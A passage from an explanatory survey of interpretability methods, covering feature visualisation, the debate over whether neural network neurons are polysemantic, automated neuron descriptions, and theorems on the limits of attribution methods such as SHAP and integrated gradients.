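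Making visualisations look realistic has drawbacks, however. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and noise, the average logit rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less plausible. They also acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose spectrum differs from that of natural photographs. A constraint that makes images look natural could therefore hide the fault an investigator is looking for.

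*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are photographs of the class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most.

To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts the values in each and pairs them by rank. Suppose a channel has values of 5, 1 and 9 at three positions in the generated image, and 2, 6 and 3 in a real one. VITAL pairs 1 with 2, 5 with 3, and 9 with 6. The average squared difference is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, and VITAL reduces it by gradient descent. An image that repeats the same eye twenty times has too many high values in some channels, so this measure discourages the repetition common in older visualisations.

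Matching activations alone could also reproduce irrelevant background. Many photographs of birds contain grass, for example, so a visualisation of a unit that responds to beaks might include grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit, which it calculates with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether two models could recognise class visualisations made from ResNet-50. One was ResNet-50 itself, and the other was CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text:

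| Images | Correct label from ResNet-50 | Correct label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier method for classes | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

ResNet-50 misclassified most of the images from the first two methods, although both methods maximised the logit of the intended class. Irrelevant features in those images apparently raised the logits of other classes even more.

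Fifty-eight people also completed three tasks. In the first, they rated from 1 to 5 how well a visualisation matched a class name. In the second, they rated how closely the visualisation of an inner unit resembled image patches that strongly activated the unit. On both tasks, VITAL received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, participants described a visualisation in their own words without knowing the class. The median similarity between their descriptions and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the alternatives, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

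The free descriptions are the most convincing of these results, because the other two tasks gave participants the answer to compare with. The second task also favoured VITAL, which builds its images to match patches of this kind. All three tasks measure whether people can recognise what is in the picture, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Görgün and colleagues note that VITAL, like its competitors, still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

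### Dataset examples and concepts

A simpler approach is to search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most. These images are real and varied, and a search can also find images that activate the unit weakly. Fel and colleagues cite evidence that such examples help people more than synthetic visualisations do.

The disadvantage of using real images is that they contain many things at once. If every strongly activating photograph shows a dog on grass, we cannot tell from the photographs whether the unit responds to the dog, its fur or the grass. Optimisation can separate what activates the unit from the things that usually appear with it, because it adds only what raises the activation. Its weakness is that it typically produces a single extreme example.

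A single optimised image can give a misleading picture of what a unit responds to, so *Feature Visualization* optimises several at once and rewards differences between them. For one unit, a single image suggested a response to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Dataset examples supported the second reading, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Rewarding difference can also add unrelated details, so the results still need to be checked against real images.

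Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out a further problem with dataset searches. If an investigator selects every image above some activation threshold, many of them will be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. They propose sampling images with a probability proportional to

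p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. This gives a smooth compromise between typical images and extreme ones. But p(x) has to come from an image-generating model, so the uncertainty about what the generator contributed returns.

Visualisations are easiest to judge when we know from other evidence what they should show. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied activation maximisation to a network that predicts human brain activity. The images for early visual areas contained small oriented edges, and the patterns became larger and more organised for later areas. The images for an area that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. These results agree with what neuroscientists already knew, and Bladon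 and Bent used no image generator that could have supplied the faces. For an area that responds to places, however, they got only parallel lines.

The optimised face image raised the predicted activity of the face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. It is therefore an exaggerated pattern that no photograph is likely to contain, rather than a typical face.

Concept methods start from concepts that people have chosen, rather than from synthetic images. *Network dissection*, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses images in which people have marked the regions showing concepts such as "lamp" or "striped". It finds the regions where a unit is most active and measures how much they overlap with the marked regions, dividing the shared area by the total area that the two sets of regions cover. The concept with the greatest overlap becomes the unit's label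 if the overlap is large enough. *Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests a whole layer for a concept. It trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for, say, striped images from those for random images. The direction that separates them represents stripes. TCAV then calculates the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" logit. Both methods can find only the concepts that people have chosen to include.

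### Whether visualisations reflect normal processing

A visualisation is useful if it shows how the network processes ordinary images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether visualisations do this by feeding them back into the network. They used the last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) because each unit there corresponds to a known class. If a visualisation of "cat" captures what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

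One study calculated the rank correlation between a network's activations for visualisations and for photographs of the same class. The scale was set so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

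The gap extended beyond the earliest layers into the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* had described units for parts of objects. Differences in the earliest layers alone might be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also have different textures. The test covered one older network and the Fourier method, so it does not show how MACO or VITAL would do. VITAL might do better because it matches activations in several layers directly, but passing the test would not prove that a visualisation is faithful.

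Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method of this kind can guarantee. They assumed an ideal visualisation that shows the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, along with both activation values. They then asked whether a person could use this information to predict the activation for a new input exactly, predict it approximately, or at least tell whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

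In the running example, where both cues lie between 0 and 1, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂) has its lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and reaches its highest value, 1, at (1, 1). The same is true of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the visualisations show these two points, they are identical for both functions. Yet at (1, 0), f is 1 because one cue is enough, while the other function is 0 because it requires both.

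Assuming a simpler function helps surprisingly little. The linear functions 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ and 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂ also share these extremes, but at (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. The proofs rule out all three kinds of prediction for neural networks in general, trained networks, convex functions, and linear functions of several inputs. All three are possible for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input, where two points determine the line. Knowing that a function changes slowly enough at least lets someone tell which extreme a new value is closer to.

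These results concern what can be guaranteed in the worst case. A real unit may behave more predictably, and an investigator usually has dataset examples as well. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualisations, but to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

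### The "cat and car" unit

Even a faithful visualisation may be hard to interpret if the unit has no single meaning. The best-known example is unit 55 in mixed4e, a late layer of GoogLeNet. When *Feature Visualization* optimised a varied set of images for it, some showed cats, others foxes and others the bodies of cars. Researchers call a unit that responds to apparently unrelated things *polysemantic*.

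The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts to represent than units stores unrelated concepts in the same units, which causes little interference if the concepts rarely occur together. The combinations would then be largely arbitrary, and studying units one by one would be a poor way to understand the network. Many researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, second networks trained to re-express a layer's activations using a larger number of features, few of them active at once.

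In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to establish the superposition account and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In Cammarata's view, the "cat and car" unit responds to a V shape. According to a Chinese news article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, flames, the pointed faces of foxes, the fronts of cars and jets of water from a fireboat all activate the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect.

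The new interpretation came from changing the visualisation method. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so an optimiser that maximises activation tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever shape the unit responds to. Cammarata's team tuned the optimisation so that its images activated the network much as real images do, and also examined the inputs that most reduced the unit's activation. The flames and water jets are good evidence that the unit responds to a V shape, because they are neither animals nor cars.

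Cammarata also blames the architecture of early networks for units that are hard to interpret. Almost none of the units in GoogLeNet's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% were after later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. These improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, not to make them easier to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had one unit for cars in general, while larger ones had several for different kinds of car.

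A more extreme test reduced one layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition would predict arbitrary mixtures, but 高 reports that all ten units remained interpretable and covered broader categories. One unit combined curves at different angles, which separate units had previously represented.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main role, 7% have two related roles and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's role spreads to related cases during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

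This makes the mixtures less arbitrary but the claim harder to test, because someone could probably connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. Watching the role spread during training is stronger evidence than finding a connection afterwards. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single job.

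### From pictures to text descriptions

Pictures are of little use for explaining neurons in a language model, so researchers describe these neurons in words. Typically, a language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description of what it responds to. Another model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Unlike a picture, the description can be scored without human judgement, by comparing the predicted activations with the actual ones.

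Early interpretability scores for neurons were low. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in a 2023 study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These figures are not directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, because the models, tools and standards for success differ.

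*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, reports more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

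Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write the descriptions and then tested them in three ways:

- A model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and could tell such passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these values for the real ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.
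- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because a vague description may be enough to distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. The second is harder, because it depends on when the neuron is active, how strongly, and how that affects the model. The third is activation maximisation with words instead of pixels, and it has the same limitation. An extreme example shows that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but not that it covers everything the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

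A description based on activating passages can also miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed the word "John" both when the prompt asked who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerned John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two subjects share only the name, which the neuron's automated description did not mention. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, but its contribution to the output is simple. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

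Such descriptions are beginning to have practical uses. In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Critics question how much this achieves. In a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's, because a label for every neuron would still not explain how thousands of them work together.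 In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions tested on ordinary text may not hold in such situations.

A reply published in November 2026 measured how many neurons matter at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss from the companion paper as a limit and found the smallest share of neurons that each of 23 open models could keep for each token without exceeding it. In the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, this share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

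| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also questions how far the companion paper's result applies to other models. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to few distinct tokens largely because each model had already sorted the tokens among its experts.

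These measurements don't test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study for that. Even if the claim were true, accounting for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model to within that 2.9% limit would involve reading roughly 286,000 neurons.

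## What can be proved about attribution methods

The main attribution methods give different scores even for a function as simple as the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂). The table lists each method's scores for the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), along with a question to which those scores are the right answer.

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if one cue changes slightly? |
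| Gradient times input; LRP with the epsilon rule | (0, 0) | How much would each cue contribute if the slope at (1, 1) held all the way down to zero? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | How far does the output fall if one cue disappears and the other stays? |
| Integrated gradients; DeepLIFT | (2/3, 1/3) | How much does each cue contribute as both rise together from the baseline? |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | How much does each cue add on average if the cues arrive in random order? |
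| LIME | (0, 0) to (½, ½), depending on the width σ | Which linear rule best fits the outputs with cues switched on and off, if inputs near the original count most? |

None of these scores is a mistake. Suppose the cues are two faults in a machine and f is the level of an alarm. Repairing only one fault won't quieten the alarm, so an engineer who wants to know the effect of a single repair needs occlusion's scores of zero. Someone dividing the cost of the alarm between the two faults needs scores that add up to 1.

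The disagreement comes entirely from the ceiling. At (0.2, 0.2), where the function is still linear, every method in the table except the raw gradient gives (0.4, 0.2). Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this using *sensitivity-n*, a property which requires that the scores for any group of n features add up to the fall in output when all n are set to their baseline values. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-rule LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion satisfy it for every n only if the model behaves linearly, and then they all agree.

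One number per feature is not enough to record how features interact. In the running example, removing either cue alone changes nothing, so each score would have to be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores would also have to add up to 1.

### The axioms

Researchers have tried to choose between methods by listing properties, or *axioms*, that a good attribution should have. Besides completeness, the most common ones are:

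- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
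- *Symmetry*: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without multiplying by the input | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, with a condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
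| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | Yes, with a condition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shapley values with a fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these methods are linear, at least when the combined model runs the two original networks side by side. The gradient fails sensitivity at the input (1, 0), where only x₁ differs from the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient is (0, 0).

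DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance because it works through the network layer by layer. For cues that are never negative, the running example has a second form:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − 2·x₁) − x₂)

At (1, 1), each of the two ReLUs has a multiplier of ½, and DeepLIFT gives (½, ½) for this version instead of the (2/3, 1/3) it gives for the original. A network that subtracts this version's output from the original's always outputs zero, but DeepLIFT gives its inputs scores of 1/6 and −1/6, which also breaks the dummy axiom. Integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) for both versions.

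Whether this counts against DeepLIFT depends on what one wants to explain. In the second network, x₁ reaches its limit before the network combines it with x₂, so the two networks compute the output differently. Someone who wants to explain the steps of a computation might want the scores to reflect this difference.

Integrated gradients is complete only under a condition that the original paper missed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is sufficient for the output not to change arbitrarily fast and for the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the line between any two inputs. The function max(x₁, x₂) does not meet this condition, because its gradient does not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On that line, software that treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0 returns attributions of (1, 0) if the network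 computes the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and (0, 1) if it computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). An ordinary input is unlikely to produce such a line by chance.

### What the uniqueness theorems justify

Shapley proved that, given the output for every coalition, only one way of dividing credit satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Take a model that outputs 1 when every feature in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and those inside it share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. The outputs of any other model are a weighted sum of these simple cases, so linearity determines its scores.

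In the running example, the output equals "x₁ is present" plus "x₂ is present" minus "both are present". The scores are therefore

(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (½, ½) = (½, ½)

The theorem takes the coalition outputs as given, so it cannot justify a choice of baseline. That choice can change Shapley values, just as it changes integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee's theorem derives SHAP from a different set of axioms, but it doesn't determine the baseline either.

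The axioms are also a choice. The *Banzhaf value* gives equal weight to every coalition, rather than to every order as the Shapley value does. Deng and colleagues describe it as the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and a rule that replaces completeness. Suppose the output is 1 if any of three cues is present and 0 otherwise. A cue then changes the output only when the other two are absent, which is one of their four possible coalitions. Each Banzhaf score is therefore 1/4 and the total is 3/4, whereas each Shapley value is 1/3 and the total is 1.

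The theoretical case for integrated gradients has had to be corrected. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) attributes the method's theoretical appeal to three claims: that it satisfies the axioms, that other methods fail at least one, and that only path methods can satisfy them all. But averaging over the paths that change one feature at a time also satisfies the axioms and gives Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged this alternative but set it aside because it required too much computation. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims.

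*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves the uniqueness of integrated gradients from stronger sets of axioms. One set includes *proportionality*, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Another axiom in the set requires that a feature's score stay the same when its units change.

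These axioms explain why integrated gradients gives the first cue 2/3 of the credit while Shapley values give it ½. If the first cue is measured in half-size units, so that y₁ = 2·x₁, the running example becomes min(1, y₁ + x₂). The output now depends only on the sum of y₁ and x₂, which are 2 and 1. Proportionality therefore requires a credit ratio of 2 to 1, which integrated gradients satisfies and Shapley values don't. Anyone who thinks two sufficient causes deserve equal credit has a reason to reject proportionality, and the theorem doesn't refute that view.

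### When different methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues showed that several layer-by-layer methods can be rewritten as gradient calculations. Epsilon-rule LRP, with a negligible ε, multiplies the input by a modified gradient in which the ratio of each unit's output to its input replaces the slope of its activation function. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 above zero and 0 below it, so in a ReLU network this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. The sigmoid function is about ½ near zero, so the ratio can become very large there. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25, so a few features can receive most of the relevance.

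DeepLIFT uses the same formula, with changes from the baseline in place of the values. If the network has no biases, its nonlinearities map zero to zero and the baseline is zero, then all the reference values are zero and DeepLIFT also gives the same scores as LRP. In such a network with ReLUs, doubling the input doubles the output and leaves the gradient unchanged, so integrated gradients gives the same scores too. In the running example, the bias of 1 creates the ceiling and makes the methods' scores differ.

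DeepLIFT often approximates integrated gradients well, but it can violate completeness when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, the output is 2, but their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4. They advise against using this formulation on recurrent networks that contain many such products.

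Deng and colleagues also describe a proof that 14 methods, including integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, all divide up the effects of individual features and the effects of features in combination. In the running example, each cue alone raises the output by 1, and both together also raise it by 1, so their combination has an effect of −1. Occlusion assigns the whole −1 to each cue, which gives attributions of (0, 0). Shapley values assign half of it to each cue, and integrated gradients assigns one-third to x₁ and two-thirds to x₂.

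*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, gives a different common description, in which many methods fit a simple model to the network over different neighbourhoods. The gradient method fits it to points extremely close to the input, SmoothGrad to noisy copies of the input, and LIME and KernelSHAP to inputs with parts switched off. Integrated gradients fits it to the network's gradients along the line from the input to the baseline, and the average of those gradients here is (2/3, 1/3).

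This helps explain the disagreements, but it also shows that an attribution can fit the model in one neighbourhood and not in another. Slopes of (0, 0) describe the running example perfectly near (1, 1) and badly near (0, 0), where the right slopes are (2, 1). According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and colleagues proved that for methods of this kind there is always some neighbourhood where the attribution does not match the model.

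### Guessing how a model behaves nearby

Readers of an attribution often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the scores from a complete and linear method cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. Their result covers integrated gradients and the usual, interventional version of SHAP.

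The running example is one case of this. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 2/3 at (1, 1), although small changes to x₁ do nothing there. The theorem shows that such cases exist for any behaviour a user might want to detect. Consider three models that each add x₂/3 to a different function of x₁:

| Part that depends on x₁ | Value at x₁ = 0 | Value at x₁ = 1 | Effect of raising x₁ slightly above 1 |
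|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, 2/3) | 0 | 2/3 | None |
| 2/3·x₁ | 0 | 2/3 | Output rises |
| min(2·x₁, 4/3 − 2/3·x₁) | 0 | 2/3 | Output falls |

With a baseline of (0, 0), every complete and linear method gives all three models scores of (2/3, 1/3). The two features do not interact, so each model is a sum of two parts that each depend on one feature, and linearity lets us score the parts separately. Completeness then sets each feature's score to the change in its part's output between the baseline and the input, which does not determine the slope at the input.

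Someone might use the scores to decide whether raising x₁ would raise or lower the output. The scores are the same for the rising and falling models, so any decision rule based on them must treat both models alike. If the rule answers "raise" with probability r, it is right with probability r for the rising model and 1 − r for the falling one, which is no better than ignoring the scores and flipping a coin with the same bias.

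The general proof does this for any two behaviours near the input. It keeps the model fixed inside the region of interest and changes it outside until the average output over the baseline produces the required score. The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the region, which is true of a black image or almost any training set. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the altered versions, as the class of large ReLU networks is.

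The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores of integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both completeness and linearity. It is easy to misread. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials that made such an inference, taking near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores without further assumptions, though it may still be true.

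The gradient is reliable for one narrow task, detecting whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. It has no baseline, so distant parts of the function can't affect it. SHAP and integrated gradients aren't guaranteed to be reliable even for this task.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe two earlier impossibility results. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a complete method cannot give scores that depend only on the weights that apply at the input. In the running example, those weights are the same at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), both near the baseline, but completeness requires the scores to total 0.3 and 0.6. Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods whose scores vary continuously can fail people who want to change a decision, because such scores cannot jump when the best direction of change switches suddenly between two similar applicants.

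### When an explanation rules something out

The theorem about guessing does not cover LIME or other methods that are not both complete and linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimal standard that applies more widely: an explanation should give its reader information about the model that the prediction alone did not.

The definition of an *informative* explanation starts with the set of models that the reader considers possible. The prediction narrows this set to models that give the same output for the input in question. The explanation narrows it again, to models that would also receive that explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was still possible once the prediction was known. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation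 would be perfectly faithful but would rule out nothing further.

It is not enough for an attribution to rule out some models. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except at its cuts, so a zero gradient shows that no cut passes exactly through the input. This excludes trees with a cut there, but trees with a cut very close to the input make the same predictions as the excluded ones on any random sample.

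| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | The gradient is bounded and cannot change too quickly |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
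| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the output has a known maximum rate of change and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |

The negative proofs all use small, hidden changes to the model. For gradients, Günther and colleagues alter the function in a tiny region around the input to give it the required slope there, without changing its outputs on the sample. SHAP values depend on more of the function, but only on its overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A random sample of continuous data almost never contains such points, so a deep tree can fit the sample and still produce any possible set of SHAP values.

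The positive proofs work because simpler models allow fewer of these changes. If a gradient can't change quickly, its value at one point limits how the function can behave nearby. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so once the sample is large enough, fitting the sample uses every leaf and none is free to produce the required explanation.

A perfect anchor is informative even for deep trees, because it guarantees the same label throughout a region. The nearest counterfactual is also informative, because every closer input must have the original label. But search algorithms usually find a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

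SHAP can fail this test even when its scores are exactly right. In a *generalised additive model*, the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and SHAP recovers each feature's contribution relative to its average. If those functions can be trees of any depth, the scores still do not constrain the model's predictions at other inputs. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

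The standard is strict in that it counts only what the reader can exclude with certainty. Suppose a model's graph is a straight line with tiny wiggles. Its gradient at one point is uninformative because a wiggle can have any slope, but a linear fit over a wider area could still roughly recover the line. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work, and they don't regard uninformative explanations as useless for exploring data or debugging code.

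Their remedy is to supply the missing information along with the explanation. In the running example, a gradient of (0, 0) at (1, 1) guarantees nothing by itself. If the explanation also states that the gradient stays at zero within a distance of 0.89 of that point, the output is guaranteed to be 1 throughout that circle. A limit on how fast the output changes would not be enough here, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump at any fold. For a large network, finding such a radius may be harder than computing the gradient.

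### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

*The Attribution Impossibility* concerns the ranking of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value, when some features are strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues define three requirements:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
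- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

Suppose a lender trains a credit model twice with different random seeds. Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, and one model relies more on income and the other on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other. If the ranking is stable, it has the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

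That is almost the whole proof. Caraker and colleagues verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The core theorem assumes only that two such models exist, and the full development contains 305 theorems and lemmas. While translating the work into Lean, they found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions.

The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often trained models differ in their feature rankings. If two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure favours neither, swapping them in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Either order is then equally likely. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues establish this only by assuming that training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

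Their estimates of the effect's size are less reliable. For gradient-boosted trees with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the dominant feature will appear in 5.26 times as many splits as its partner. The measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees.

One proposal is to give up completeness by averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and reporting ties. With at least 25 models, the order of two features that really differ in importance flips less than 1% of the time. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while an applicant rejected by one particular model needs to know which features that model used.

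### Worst cases and trained networks

All these negative results rely on models that someone could construct but that training might never produce. A user who knew that training never produced them could draw conclusions that the theorems don't support in general. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks for each dataset and examined 20 test examples per network.

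The correct answers came from moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. The test was whether attributions could predict which way the output moved and whether the feature mattered much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

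Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for a local slope to stay accurate over a wider range. The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region. The experiments still make it less likely that ordinary training removes the problem, at least for small networks and this kind of question.

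Their advice is to define the question precisely and, where possible, put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, one can sample values from that range and run the model on each. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. If the feature has no effect over a range of width δ, the test never raises a false alarm. If it changes the output by at least ε somewhere in the range, n samples detect this with probability

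1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five samples give a 92% chance of detection. The number of samples needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model. An attribution takes far less computation and covers every pixel at once, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

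## Tests that remove parts of the input

The usual way to test an attribution on a real network is to delete features in order of their scores, highest first, and measure how far the output falls. If the ranking is right, the first deletions should cause most of the drop.

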